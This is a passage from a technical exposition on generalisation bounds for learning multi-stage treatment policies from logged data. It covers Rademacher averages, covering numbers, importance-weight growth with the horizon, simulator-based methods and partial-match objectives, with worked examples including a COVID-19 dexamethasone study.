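In real use the stages depend on one another, because a different first treatment would lead to a different second visit. In the logged data they do not. The history before each decision is whatever the doctors recorded, and no choice of policy alters it. Whether a policy matches the logged action at stage t therefore depends only on its rule for stage t. If the rules for stage t produce Nₜ patterns, the sequences produce at most N₁ × … × N_T patterns of complete matches. The logarithms add, and

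Rad_S ≤ √(2 Σₜ dₜ ln(en/dₜ) / n)

With dimension 5 at each stage and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.25 for one stage and 0.43 for three. It grows in proportion to the square root of the number of stages, ignoring the weights, whose effect is usually much larger.

If the same rule applies at every stage, such as a cut-off on a weighted sum of the latest measurements, the class has far fewer members than the product. Three stages then give 3,000 histories for one rule of dimension 5, and the bound is 0.27. The class is larger if each rule uses everything recorded so far. Suppose doctors take ten measurements before each decision and the rules are linear in all past measurements and treatments. The dimensions are then 11, 22 and 33, and the bound rises from 0.35 for one stage to 0.79 for three, although the Rademacher average for a match indicator can never exceed 0.5. Recentring lowers the bound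 only to 0.40.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Pattern counting treats two policies that differ on a single patient as entirely different. Their scores are nearly equal for every outcome of the coins, so a better measure would group them together. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them, where distance is the root mean square difference on the logged trajectories. Replacing each policy by its nearest representative costs at most ε, and Massart's lemma handles the representatives:

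Rad_S ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε) / n)

A single value of ε forces a compromise, because a fine grid has many members and a coarse grid has a large error. Dudley's chaining method uses all scales at once. It has four steps for functions with values between 0 and 1.

1. Take the distances εⱼ = 2⁻ʲ. At ε₀ = 1 the zero function alone covers the class. At each smaller distance, choose a cover with N(εⱼ) members.
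2. Let gⱼ be the member of the j-th cover nearest to g. Then g is the sum of the links gⱼ − gⱼ₋₁ plus a remainder, and the remainder contributes at most the last distance.
3. There are at most N(εⱼ)² different links at level j, and each has root mean square at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ. By Massart's lemma, level j contributes at most 6εⱼ√(ln N(εⱼ)/n).
4. Since εⱼ = 2(εⱼ − εⱼ₊₁), the sum over levels is at most an integral:

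Rad_S ≤ (12/√n) ∫₀^½ √(ln N(ε)) dε

Fine levels have many links, but the links are short, so their total contribution can stay small. If the covering number grows too fast for the integral to converge at zero, the chaining can stop at a chosen distance α. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows that stopping there adds at most 4α to the bound. Sonoda and colleagues checked the same steps in Lean, including the comparison between the sum and the integral.

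For a class of VC dimension d, Haussler's inequality shows that at most e(d+1)(2e/h)^d policies are needed so that every policy in the class differs from one of them on at most a fraction h of the histories. This limit does not depend on n, so the integral is at most a constant times √d, and the Rademacher average is at most a constant times √(d/n). As *II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) notes, this removes the logarithm of n from the bound. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) gives a regret bound of the same order for a single decision between two actions.

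The integral gives the correct rate, but its constants make the bound larger than the one from Sauer's and Massart's lemmas at any realistic sample size. With d = 5 and n = 1,000, the integral with Haussler's inequality gives 0.99, while the two lemmas give 0.25. The logarithm grows so slowly that the integral gives the smaller bound only beyond 10⁴⁰ trajectories.

The threshold rule confirms that the logarithm is an artefact of the proof. If patients are ordered by test result, a threshold's score is the sum of the coins on one side of it, so the best score is the highest point of a random walk. For n = 1,000, the exact average of the best score, divided by n, is 0.025, and it shrinks like 1/√n with no logarithm. Massart's lemma gives 0.12 using the exact count of 1,001 patterns.

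### Distances between sequences of rules

Covering numbers can also measure the richness of multi-stage policy classes, given a suitable distance between policies. *Policy Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data* (Sakaguchi, 2026) uses the Hamming distance between two sequences of rules, which is the fraction of logged trajectories on which they choose different actions at one or more stages. A trajectory on which two policies differ only at the last stage counts as much as one on which they differ at every stage. This suits importance weighting, where a single mismatch between a policy's action and the logged action sets the trajectory's weight to zero.

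The distance between two sequences is at most the sum of the distances between their rules at each stage. Covering every stage to within ε/T therefore covers the sequences to within ε, and the covering number for the full sequence is at most the product of the stages' covering numbers. Sakaguchi assumes that the logarithm of each stage's covering number grows no faster than ε^(−ω), where ω is below ½. The integral for the full sequence then grows at most like T^((1+ω)/2). When ω is ¼, going from one stage to three multiplies this bound by about 2.0, compared with 1.7 if it grew with the square root of T. The extra growth occurs because each stage needs a finer cover as T increases. Decision trees of fixed depth satisfy the assumption, and so do classes of finite VC dimension when there are two actions.

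The integral in this theory uses N(ε²) where Dudley's formula has N(ε), because two match indicators that differ on a fraction h of trajectories have a root mean square difference of √h. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) makes the same conversion for single decisions and derives a bound on the Rademacher average for differences between policies. The leading factor in that bound is 27.2√2 × (κ + 8), where κ is the integral. Even if κ were zero, this factor would be 308, and the sample would have to exceed 94,000 before the bound fell below the typical difference between two policies' scores.

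### Weights and rewards

The calculations so far cover match indicators, but the theorem uses the average for g_π, which includes weights and rewards. For trajectory i, g_π(τᵢ) = cᵢ mᵢ(π), where cᵢ is the total reward divided by the probability that the logging policy gave to the logged actions, and mᵢ(π) is the probability that π gives to them. Only mᵢ(π) depends on π.

The contraction lemma removes the factors cᵢ at the price of the largest one, c = maxᵢ |cᵢ|:

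E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢcᵢmᵢ(π) ≤ c × E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢmᵢ(π)

The proof for multipliers like these treats the left-hand side as a function of one multiplier, cᵢ. This function is convex, because a supremum of linear functions is convex and averaging preserves convexity. It takes the same value at cᵢ and −cᵢ, because the coin is fair. Such a function cannot decrease as cᵢ moves away from zero, so raising every multiplier to c cannot lower the average, and c then factors out. The general lemma allows any function whose slope is at most c in place of multiplication. Kallus uses it to remove inverse logging probabilities when bounding the complexity of a policy class.

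Massart's lemma can give a bound without using the largest weight. The multipliers do not depend on the policy, so g_π has no more patterns than the match indicator. The lemma therefore applies directly to g_π, with r equal to the largest root mean square of g_π over the policies in the class. For the dataset of twenty patients, the choices compare as follows.

| Calculation | Limit on the empirical Rademacher average |
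|---|---|
| Exact average over the coins | 8.2 |
| Massart's lemma with the root mean square of g_π | 15.5 |
| Contraction lemma, with the exact average for match indicators (0.115) | 19.1 |
| Massart's lemma with the largest value of g_π (166.7) in place of the root mean square | 62.1 |

The root mean square matters because large weights occur only on rare sequences. A sequence with logging probability p has weight 1/p, but the weight is nonzero on only a fraction p of trajectories, so its root mean square is about 1/√p. For AA, the weight is 6.7 and the root mean square is 2.6.

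The contraction lemma is more useful for policies that compute a score and turn it into probabilities. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (London, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies single decisions with softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Maurer's extension of the lemma handles functions of several scores at once, so the complexity of the scoring functions can be used to bound that of the policies. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is the scoring functions' complexity multiplied by √2 divided by the minimum logging probability, a factor of 4.7 if that minimum is 0.3. Over T stages, the product of the probabilities depends on T separate numbers, and Maurer's version gives a bound of √(2T) times the sum of the stages' Rademacher averages. That grows like T^1.5, so for deterministic rules it is better to count patterns.

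### Linear rules, trees, kernels and neural networks

The table gives bounds on the Rademacher average of the match indicators for one decision between two actions, with 1,000 patients and ten recorded variables. Recentring the indicators halves every bound obtained by counting patterns.

| Class | What determines its richness | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on one variable, chosen in advance | d = 1 | 0.12 |
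| Tree of depth 1 | One split | 0.15 |
| Tree of depth 2 | Three splits | 0.25 |
| Linear rule on all ten variables | d = 11 | 0.35 |
| Tree of depth 3 | Seven splits | 0.37 |
| Tree of depth 4 | Fifteen splits | 0.55 |
| Logistic policy with a Gaussian kernel, norm at most 10 | Norm | 0.08 |

For trees, the patterns can be counted directly. Each split chooses one of p variables and one of n + 1 cut-points, and each leaf chooses one of K actions, so trees of depth L produce at most (p(n+1))^(2^L − 1) × K^(2^L) patterns. The logarithm of this count grows only logarithmically with p, but roughly doubles with each extra level of depth. Sakaguchi's two-stage simulations use depth-1 trees on 20 variables at the first stage and depth-2 trees on 22 variables at the second. By the product rule, the limit for this class at n = 1,000 is 0.30.

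Kernel classes show that the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of richness. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two histories, and the class contains weighted combinations of these similarities. With a Gaussian kernel, the class can match any assignment of actions to distinct histories, so rules that take the sign of the score have infinite VC dimension. But if the norm of the scoring function is at most Λ, the Rademacher average of the scores is at most ΛΓ/√n, where Γ² is the largest value of K(x, x). This is because the best function for a given set of coins points along the sum of the signed histories in the kernel's feature space, and the random signs make the length of that sum grow only like √n. For a Gaussian kernel Γ is 1, and since the logistic function has slope at most ¼, the contraction lemma gives a bound of Λ/(4√n) for logistic policies. The bound ΛΓ/√n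 also holds for linear scores with a coefficient vector of bounded norm, whatever the number of variables.

Averages of many trees produce far more patterns than single trees, but their Rademacher average is no larger. For a given set of coin flips, the score is linear in the function, so one of the original trees attains the maximum over all weighted averages. London and colleagues use this fact for boosting, which adds up many small trees. Their bound depends on the sum of the ensemble weights instead of the number of trees.

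Neural networks and random forests have finite Natarajan dimensions, according to *Policy learning "without" overlap*. However, even with recentring, the bound from counting patterns is informative only when n exceeds about 5.4 times the dimension, and a large network's dimension is typically at least its number of weights. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) instead applies Dudley's integral to networks whose weight matrices have bounded norms. A class of large networks with small weights can then have low complexity, though the bound grows with the product of the layers' norms.

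### Computing the average by simulation

An analyst can also estimate the average itself with the policy search on randomly signed rewards described earlier. Kallus writes the exact value as a mean over all 2ⁿ sign patterns. A thousand trajectories have about 10³⁰¹ patterns, so the analyst has to sample them at random.

For one decision between two actions, each draw of the coins gives an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples. If trajectory i has a positive reward and its coin shows heads, the score improves when the policy chooses the logged action. If the coin shows tails, the score improves when the policy chooses the other action. The action that improves the score is the trajectory's label, and cᵢ is its weight.

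1. Toss n coins and set the labels.
2. Find the policy in the class with the lowest weighted classification error.
3. Subtract that error from the total importance of the trajectories that came up heads, and divide by n.
4. Repeat with new coins and average the results.

If all the cᵢ equal 1, the Rademacher complexity is ½ minus the lowest error rate that any policy in the class achieves on random labels, averaged over draws of the labels. At n = 1,000, the standard deviation between draws is at most 0.03, so averaging 25 draws gives a standard error of at most about 0.006.

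The search in step 2 is the difficult part. Exact algorithms exist for shallow trees, and Sakaguchi uses one. Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, recommend a similar program, PolicyTree, for trees and cost-sensitive classification for linear rules. For general classes, London and colleagues describe minimising the weighted error as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers commonly replace the error count with a smooth substitute, as Kallus does in reducing policy learning to a support vector machine. This makes the search fast but inexact.

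Finding the policy that best fits the random signs is even harder with several stages. To fit a negative sign, the policy can deviate from the logged actions at any one of the T stages, so the task no longer splits into separate classification problems. Sakaguchi notes that if the class has L rules at each stage, optimising backwards from the last stage takes T × L evaluations, while a joint search takes L^T. For L = 1,000 and T = 3, that is 3,000 evaluations against a billion. Backward optimisation is guaranteed to find the best sequence only if the later rules can pick the best available action for every history. With random signs, that would require a class able to fit noise perfectly, so the faster method gives no reliable upper limit on the richness of the simple classes that make the bound useful.

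## How fast does the bound grow with the number of decisions?

The bound grows exponentially with the number of stages T because of the importance weights. Longer treatment sequences also make the policy class richer, but this raises the bound only about as fast as the square root of T. Suppose the logging policy gives every action it takes a probability of at least c. When a trajectory matches a deterministic policy, its weight is one divided by the product of T such probabilities, so it can reach c^(−T). If total rewards lie between 0 and M, the range B in the main theorem is M × c^(−T).

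The range B multiplies both terms of the bound. The deviation term is B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and by the contraction lemma the complexity term is at most 2B times the Rademacher average of the match indicators. Because B grows as c^(−T), keeping the error below ε takes on the order of c^(−2T)/ε² trajectories. If the logging policy chooses uniformly between two actions, c is ½ and each extra decision quadruples the number of trajectories needed.

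The factor c^(−T) is a worst case. In the two-visit trial, the smallest probability at any stage is 0.3, so the factor is 0.3^(−2) ≈ 11.1. The largest weight that occurs is only 1/(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 6.7, because the first treatment always has probability 0.5.

### Ten decisions by coin toss

Suppose a coin toss chose between two actions at every stage, and the analyst has 10,000 trajectories, each with a total reward of 1. Every policy then has value 1.

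| Decisions | Largest weight | Expected trajectories that match a given policy | Standard deviation of its estimate | Deviation term, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 0.32 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 401 |

With ten decisions, about 10 of the 10,000 trajectories match any one deterministic policy, and these provide all the information about it. With fifteen decisions, 74% of datasets contain no matching trajectory, so the estimate is zero.

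The deviation term doubles with each decision, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2. This is because McDiarmid's inequality depends on the largest weight, regardless of how rarely it occurs. Here the average squared weight is 2^T, while the square of the largest weight is 2^(2T). Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, bounds the error for one fixed policy at ten decisions by 0.89 instead of 12.5. For 1,000 policies, rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a bound based on the range alone requires about 556 million trajectories, while one that also uses the variance requires 2.2 million. Half of the exponent in c^(−2T) therefore comes from using McDiarmid's inequality in the proof.

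How fast the bound grows also depends on how much the evaluated policies differ from the logging policy. If the logging policy chooses between two actions by coin toss and the evaluated policy gives each action a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the evaluated policy's weight after ten stages is at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and its average squared weight is at most 1.5. Such a policy is easy to evaluate, but it differs little from the logging policy.

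### Trajectory trees

Early work on the problem avoided weights by using a simulator. Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced the trajectory tree in 1999, and *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes how it works. The simulator draws one next state for every possible action from the starting state, then does the same from each of those states, and so on for T stages. A policy determines a single path through the tree, and the reward along that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Averaging over m independent trees reduces the noise.

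The same trees can be used to evaluate every policy, and the estimates use no weights, so B is the range of the total reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, 530 trees are enough for the 1,000 policies in the example above, whatever the horizon. Instead, the size of each tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and ten stages, one tree takes 2,046 calls to the simulator, and 530 trees take 1.1 million. With twenty stages, 530 trees take 1.1 billion calls.

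The Rademacher argument also works for infinite policy classes. A ten-stage tree has 1,023 points at which a policy must choose. If a single rule from a class of VC dimension 5 makes all the choices, Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns of choices at those points, and the logarithm of that limit grows only linearly with the number of decisions, T. With 1,000 trees and rewards between 0 and 1, the full bound is 0.40 for ten decisions and 0.49 for twenty.

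### PEGASUS

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), a method from 2000, also removes the exponential tree. It needs a slightly stronger simulator that takes its random numbers from the user. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability ⅓ and to another with probability ⅔. The simulator receives a number p between 0 and 1 and moves to the first state if p is at most ⅓ and to the second otherwise, so fixing p determines the outcome.

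The analyst draws m starting states, each with its own list of random numbers, and reuses these "scenarios" for every policy. Each policy always follows the same path on a given scenario, so its estimated value is a deterministic function that any optimiser can search. Ng and Jordan treat each scenario as a compact form of a trajectory tree, and the earlier proof carries over although the branches are no longer independent. For two actions, the number of scenarios that guarantees uniform convergence does not depend on the number of states and is polynomial in the VC dimension, the size of the rewards relative to ε, and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards.

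In the running example, 530 scenarios with ten decisions need 5,300 random numbers. Trying all 1,000 policies on these scenarios takes 5.3 million simulated steps. With twenty decisions it takes 10.6 million, about a hundredth of what the trees require.

With infinitely many actions, the guarantee requires a simple policy class and also depends on how the simulator turns random numbers into next states. Ng and Jordan recommend the simplest implementation. Logged data poses a larger obstacle, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness with the same random events and a different drug.

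### What Peshkin and Shelton's table compares

Peshkin and Shelton returned to importance weights in 2002, with the aim of learning from few interactions and without a simulator. They bounded the error of the self-normalised estimate over a whole policy class. They then set their result beside a version of the Kearns method called reusable trajectories, in which a random policy generates the experience and each policy's estimate uses only the part consistent with it. For two actions chosen by coin toss, the sample sizes are proportional to

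- likelihood ratios: (M/ε)² × 2^(4T) × (1 − b)^(4T) × (metric entropy + log(8/δ))
- reusable trajectories: (M/ε)² × 2^(2T) × (VC dimension) × (T + log(M/ε) + log(1/δ)) × log T

Here b is the smallest probability that any evaluated policy gives to an action. Metric entropy, the logarithm of a covering number, is a finer measure of richness than the VC dimension. The table lists sample sizes that suffice, although its heading calls them lower bounds, so a method may need far fewer samples.

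For deterministic policies, b is 0, so at ten decisions the exponential factor is 1.1 trillion for likelihood ratios and 1.0 million for reusable trajectories. Likelihood ratios have the smaller factor only if every judged policy gives each action a probability of at least 0.29. The likelihood-ratio factor is the fourth power of the largest weight because of how Peshkin and Shelton handle the self-normalised estimate. For the plain average, McDiarmid's inequality gives only the square.

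Learning would have been infeasible in Peshkin and Shelton's own experiment if those factors described what happens in practice. A simulated cart carries loads along a line for 100 steps and needs one bit of memory to know whether it is loaded. Policies without memory learned fastest but settled well below the best possible return of 13, and each further increase in memory slowed learning. However, the learner was still collecting data, and half of its trials followed the best policy found so far. Peshkin and Shelton treat all the trials as draws from the mixture of policies that produced them, so a policy that produced a share s of the trials never has a weight above 1/s, however long the horizon. An analyst with a fixed set of records cannot add trials from promising policies in this way.

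| Method | What it needs | Growth with the horizon | Factor for two actions, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights, bounded by their range | Logs and logging probabilities | c^(−2T) | 1.0 million |
| Importance weights, bounded by their variance | Logs and logging probabilities | c^(−T) | 1,024 |
| Peshkin and Shelton's bound, deterministic policies | Logs and logging probabilities | 2^(4T) | 1.1 trillion |
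| Reusable trajectories | A simulator that can start from any state | 2^(2T) | 1.0 million |
| Trajectory trees | A simulator that can start from any state | Size of each tree | 2,046 calls per tree |
| PEGASUS | A simulator that accepts random numbers | Polynomial | 10 steps per scenario |

### Is the remaining growth the proof's fault?

A better inequality cuts c^(−2T) to c^(−T), but no inequality can cut it much further without more assumptions. Suppose the class contains a single policy and the coin-toss log has 100 trajectories of ten decisions. In 91% of datasets, no trajectory matches the policy. If the reward can depend arbitrarily on the whole sequence of actions, those datasets look the same whether the policy's value is 0 or 1.

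Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove that the growth can persist even when the learner chooses every action. They build a family of problems with K actions and T stages:

1. Each stage has a good state and a bad state, and the learner sees the same observation in both.
2. One secret sequence of actions keeps the process in the good states. Any wrong action moves it to the bad states for the rest of the trajectory.
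3. Every reward is zero until the end. The final reward is then a coin toss that pays 1 with probability ½ + ε if all the actions were correct, and with probability ½ otherwise.

The class contains all K^T sequences of actions, and each is the best policy for exactly one problem in the family. Trying a wrong sequence doesn't reveal which action was wrong, so the learner in effect faces K^T slot machines, one of which pays slightly more than the rest. Finding it reliably takes about 1/ε² tries per machine, or on the order of K^T/ε² trajectories in total. With two actions, ten stages and ε = 0.1, the inequality in the proof implies that any learner has at most a two-thirds chance of success after 44,000 trajectories.

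The logarithm of the number of policies in this family is only T ln K, so any bound that depends on the horizon, and on the size of the class only through its logarithm, must still grow exponentially with the horizon. PEGASUS does not avoid this growth either, because it needs few scenarios but its search may have to run all 1,024 sequences on them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a learner that has a list of functions, one of which gives the correct expected future reward for every history and action. Their construction depends on the learner being unable to tell good states from bad ones, and problems where the current state reveals all that matters can avoid exponential growth.

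### Which kinds of access help

Gene Li's thesis asks how much the answer changes with the way a learner may collect data. Its starting point is a worst-case lower bound for a policy class Π and a set of states X. Even with a simulator that can start from any state and action, some class requires on the order of

min{K^T, |Π|, |X| × K} / ε²

samples. A learner that can act in the environment can nearly reach each of the three quantities by a different method. It can run every policy in turn, which costs about |Π|/ε². It can learn the effect of each action in each state, which costs about |X|K/ε². Or it can act at random and apply importance weights, which takes on the order of K^T ln|Π|/ε² trajectories. Only random action leaves the kind of log described in the coin-toss example. A learner comparing two ten-stage treatment plans could simply run both, but an analyst with a random log has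 to wait for matches.

In the thesis, Li then looks for better guarantees based on the spanning capacity, which depends only on the policy class. If the learner has a simulator that can restart from states, the spanning capacity determines how many samples the worst problem requires. If the learner can only run policies from the beginning, some classes require a number of samples that grows faster than any power of the spanning capacity. Even a restartable simulator does not guarantee that a learner can exploit an environment that is easy to cover. Li constructs a case where one distribution would reach every relevant state, yet the learner still needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

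Other kinds of access do help, under conditions:

- **Questions to an expert.** The learner may ask how good an action is if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert's policy belongs to the class, the sample size is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions and ln|Π|. If it does not, the sample size can grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity.
- **Restarts from a broad distribution of states.** These suffice if the class also meets a strict condition called policy completeness. If nothing is assumed about the class, they do not.
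- **Both broad restarts and returns to states already visited.** Together they make learning efficient in problems where a small number of hidden states generate the observations and each observation comes from only one of them.

An analyst who has only logged data, such as medical records, cannot choose which policies to run. Every lower bound for a learner that can choose also holds for this analyst, because the learner could have run the logging policy.

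### Giving credit for partial matches

Ye and colleagues change the quantity that the learner maximises. Instead of discarding a patient whose treatment departs from the policy once, they count the share of stages that match:

J(π) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ωₜ 1(aₜ = π(hₜ)) / (μ(a₁ | h₁) × … × μ(a_T | h_T)) ]

The stage weights ωₜ are non-negative and add up to 1. Stage-aware learning (SAL) uses equal weights. In stage-weighted learning (SWL), a neural network that predicts the total reward also estimates how much each stage matters. SAL belongs to a family of methods that multiply the reward by a function of the number of matched stages. If that function is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise, the objective is the usual importance-weighted value. SWL doesn't belong to this family unless its weights are equal, because the factor multiplying its reward also depends on which stages match.

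In the two-visit trial, dividing by the logging probabilities makes every treatment sequence count equally. For the policy AA, the objective adds all of AA's reward, half of AB's and half of BA's:

J(AA) = 25 + ½ × 15 + ½ × 23 = 44

No patient can have a reward above 25, so J cannot be the policy's value. The other policies score 42 for BA, 34 for AB and 32 for BB. A learner needs only the order of the policies, which is the same for these scores as for the true values of 25, 23, 15 and 13.

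Partial credit makes the comparison of AA and BA more precise. The gap is 2 under either criterion, but with twenty patients the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 16.8 when only complete matches count and 9.6 with partial credit. Counting only complete matches would take about three times as many patients to reach the same precision.

The objective can also rank policies in the wrong order, because it scores the first treatment by its average reward over all later treatments, including the bad ones. In the trial, the rewards are 25 for AA, 15 for AB, 23 for BA and 13 for BB. If the reward for AB were 5, J would be 39 for AA and 42 for BA, so the learner would choose BA even though AA has the higher reward. This happens whenever the reward for AB is below 11.

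Ye and colleagues call the condition that rules this out optimal treatment dominance. At each stage, the best treatment must have the highest expected reward even after allowing for later mistakes. They calculate the risk of those mistakes from the logging policy's choices, because their proof treats the logging probabilities as constants that drop out. Their trial breaks that assumption, since the second treatment repeats the first with probability 0.3. Under the published condition, starting with A scores 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 15 = 18 and starting with B scores 20, so the condition fails even though the objective picks the best policy in this trial. The two versions of the condition agree when later treatments are assigned with equal probabilities.

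Dividing each stage's term only by that stage's own logging probability would make the published condition exact. The objective would then measure the effect of changing one decision and leaving the others to the logging policy. The largest weight would be 1/c, so it would not grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In the trial, however, the learner would choose B first and end up with BA.

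### The finite-sample theorem

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and M, that the logging probabilities are known and at least c, and that the class can represent the best rule. It also assumes that covering the class of scoring functions at distance u takes a number of functions whose logarithm is at most C × u^(−2α), for some α between 0 and 1. Since the match indicator jumps, the learner replaces it with a logistic curve of steepness λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the best J in the class and the smoothed estimate for the chosen policy is at most

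(M/c^T) Σₜ ωₜεₜ + (6(α+1)/α) × [αC₁√(T/n) × (λM/(4c^T))^α]^(1/(α+1)) + (9M/c^T) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where C₁ is a constant and εₜ is the largest difference between the indicator and the curve at stage t.

The proof applies the earlier ghost-sample argument to the smoothed objective, with M/c^T as the range B. It uses McDiarmid's inequality twice, which gives a deviation term of 3M/c^T times the square root. The worst-case deviation enters the final comparison three times, so the coefficient becomes 9M/c^T.

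The middle term bounds the Rademacher average by a covering argument. The logistic curve has slope at most λ/4, and covers of the T separate stages combine into a cover of the whole sequence. Ye and colleagues use a cover at a single distance, chosen to give the best bound. The error shrinks like n^(−1/(2α+2)), so for α = ½, halving the error takes eight times as many patients. Dudley's integral would give the faster rate n^(−1/2) for every α below 1. For functions with k bounded derivatives in d variables, α is d/(2k) and the theorem's rate is n^(−k/(d+2k)), which differs from the exponent printed in the paper.

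The first term is less certain to shrink. Ye and colleagues state that it vanishes exponentially fast as the curve steepens with n, but this requires every score to keep a minimum distance from zero. Otherwise the largest difference stays at ½, because the curve passes through ½ at a score of zero. A steeper curve also enlarges the middle term, which does not shrink if λ grows in proportion to n and α is ½ or more.

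The bound still depends on the product of logging probabilities. The factor M/c^T multiplies the first and last terms and is raised to the power α/(α+1) in the middle term. Partial matching cannot remove this factor, because a patient who matches at every stage still receives the full weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten decisions made by coin toss and 5,000 patients, the last term alone is 177.

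This number should be judged relative to J, which is on the same inflated scale. When all actions have equal logging probabilities, every patient's weight is 2^T, which multiplies all the scores equally and does not affect which policy scores best. When the probabilities vary, the weights vary too, and a few patients can dominate the objective as they dominate the usual estimate.

### Simulations with up to thirty decisions

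The simulated patients have 20 measurements that change with treatment. Choosing treatments by coin toss earns a reward of about 0, and choosing the best treatment at every stage earns about 1. Ye and colleagues trained each method on 80% of the data and repeated each experiment 50 times. With ten decisions and 5,000 patients, they varied how often the logged treatment was the best one.

| Chance that a logged treatment is the best one | Expected patients with ten best treatments, of 4,000 in training | Reward under the logging policy | Full matching (BOWL) | Partial matching (SAL) |
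|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 430 | 0.598 | 0.659 | 0.686 |
| 0.7 | 113 | 0.400 | 0.578 | 0.657 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 0.200 | 0.455 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.001 | 0.347 | 0.624 |

BOWL is a version of outcome-weighted learning that relies on complete matches. As these become rare, its reward falls by almost half, while SAL's falls by less than a tenth. SAL's advantage is also greater with fewer patients. With ten decisions and 500 patients, SAL scored 0.378, BOWL 0.157, and C-learning, the best rival, 0.224. C-learning combines a model of outcomes with weighted classification. With thirty decisions and 1,000 patients, the chance that even one patient in the training set completely matches the best policy is less than one in a million, but SAL scored 0.341 and C-learning 0.190.

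The choice of credit function matters too. Ye and colleagues tried weighting each number of matches by its true probability in the data. When treatments were assigned by coin toss, this scored only 0.308, because matching one stage in ten earns as much credit as matching nine. SWL scored almost the same as SAL when all stages mattered about equally, and better when a few stages determined most of the reward.

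The simulated rewards suit the method. Each stage adds a bonus for the right treatment, regardless of what happens at other stages. Partial credit can mislead when a good first treatment relies on a good second one, and that never happens in these simulations.

### Dexamethasone for COVID-19

The real application uses University of California records of 31,520 hospitalised COVID-19 patients, 2,333 of whom entered intensive care. At each stage, the policy uses 38 measurements to decide whether to give the steroid dexamethasone, with the aim of shortening the stay. The figures below are average days in hospital or intensive care, estimated over 20 random splits of the data.

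| Patients | Recorded stay | C-learning | SAL | SWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 5 decisions (623) | 14.9 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Intensive care, 8 decisions (345) | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Inpatients, 5 decisions (3,256) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Inpatients, 10 decisions (1,419) | 8.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

These gains are much less certain than the simulated ones. The learning step uses partial matches, but the scores come from the self-normalised importance-weighted estimate, which counts only patients whose treatment agreed with the policy at every stage. If coin tosses had decided the treatment, fewer than one of 284 patients (a fifth of the 1,419) would be expected to match a ten-stage policy. Doctors tend to continue a drug or never start it, so real matches are probably more common than this for policies that do the same, and rarer for policies that switch. The spread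 across splits is correspondingly wide. For intensive care with five decisions, it is 4.7 days for SWL and 10.3 days for C-learning, both larger than the 3.7-day gap between the two methods.

The choice of patients also raises doubt, because each analysis includes only people who had the stated number of decisions and later recovered. Treatment can affect both, and the number of decisions is closely tied to the length of stay, which the policy is meant to shorten. The theorem also assumes that the logging probabilities are known, but here they are estimated with a logistic regression.

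## Does adding a model of outcomes tighten the bound?

With a model of outcomes, the analyst can apply importance weights to prediction errors instead of whole rewards. If the predictions are good, the estimates vary less and the bound on regret shrinks, sometimes by a large factor. The weights stay the same, so the bound still grows with the number of decisions.

### The score for one decision

Suppose the doctors in the two-visit trial chose the whole sequence at once, so that AA is a single action with logging probability 0.15. Let m(h, a) be the expected reward of action a for a patient with history h, m̂(h, a) a model's prediction of it, and μ̂(a | h) the known or estimated logging probability. For patient i, who received action aᵢ and had reward rᵢ, the doubly robust score of action a is

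Γ̂ᵢ(a) = m̂(hᵢ, a) + [1(aᵢ = a) / μ̂(a | hᵢ)] × (rᵢ − m̂(hᵢ, a))

The estimated value of a policy is the average score of the actions it would choose.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 22 for the sequence AA, whose true reward is 25. A patient who received another sequence contributes 22, and a patient who received AA contributes 22 plus a correction of 3/0.15 = 20, for a total of 42. The average over the log is 0.85 × 22 + 0.15 × 42 = 25, so the correction removes the model's error. With twenty patients, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.6, compared with 13.3 for plain weighting. The range B for this policy falls from 166.7 to 20.

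Rewards in the trial have no randomness, which makes the method look better than it would with noisy rewards. If the rewards of patients on the same treatment had a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for AA would have a standard deviation of 2.9 even with a perfect model, because the weights would still multiply the noise.

### Why the two errors multiply

A patient with history h receives action a with probability μ(a | h), so the expected correction is (μ/μ̂) × (m − m̂). Adding the prediction and subtracting the true value gives the bias of the score:

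E[Γ̂(a) | h] − m(h, a) = (m̂ − m) × (μ̂ − μ) / μ̂

The bias is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the analyst estimates the logging probability of AA as 0.18 instead of 0.15. The model alone is wrong by 3 and plain weighting by 4.2, while the doubly robust estimate averages 24.5, an error of 0.5.

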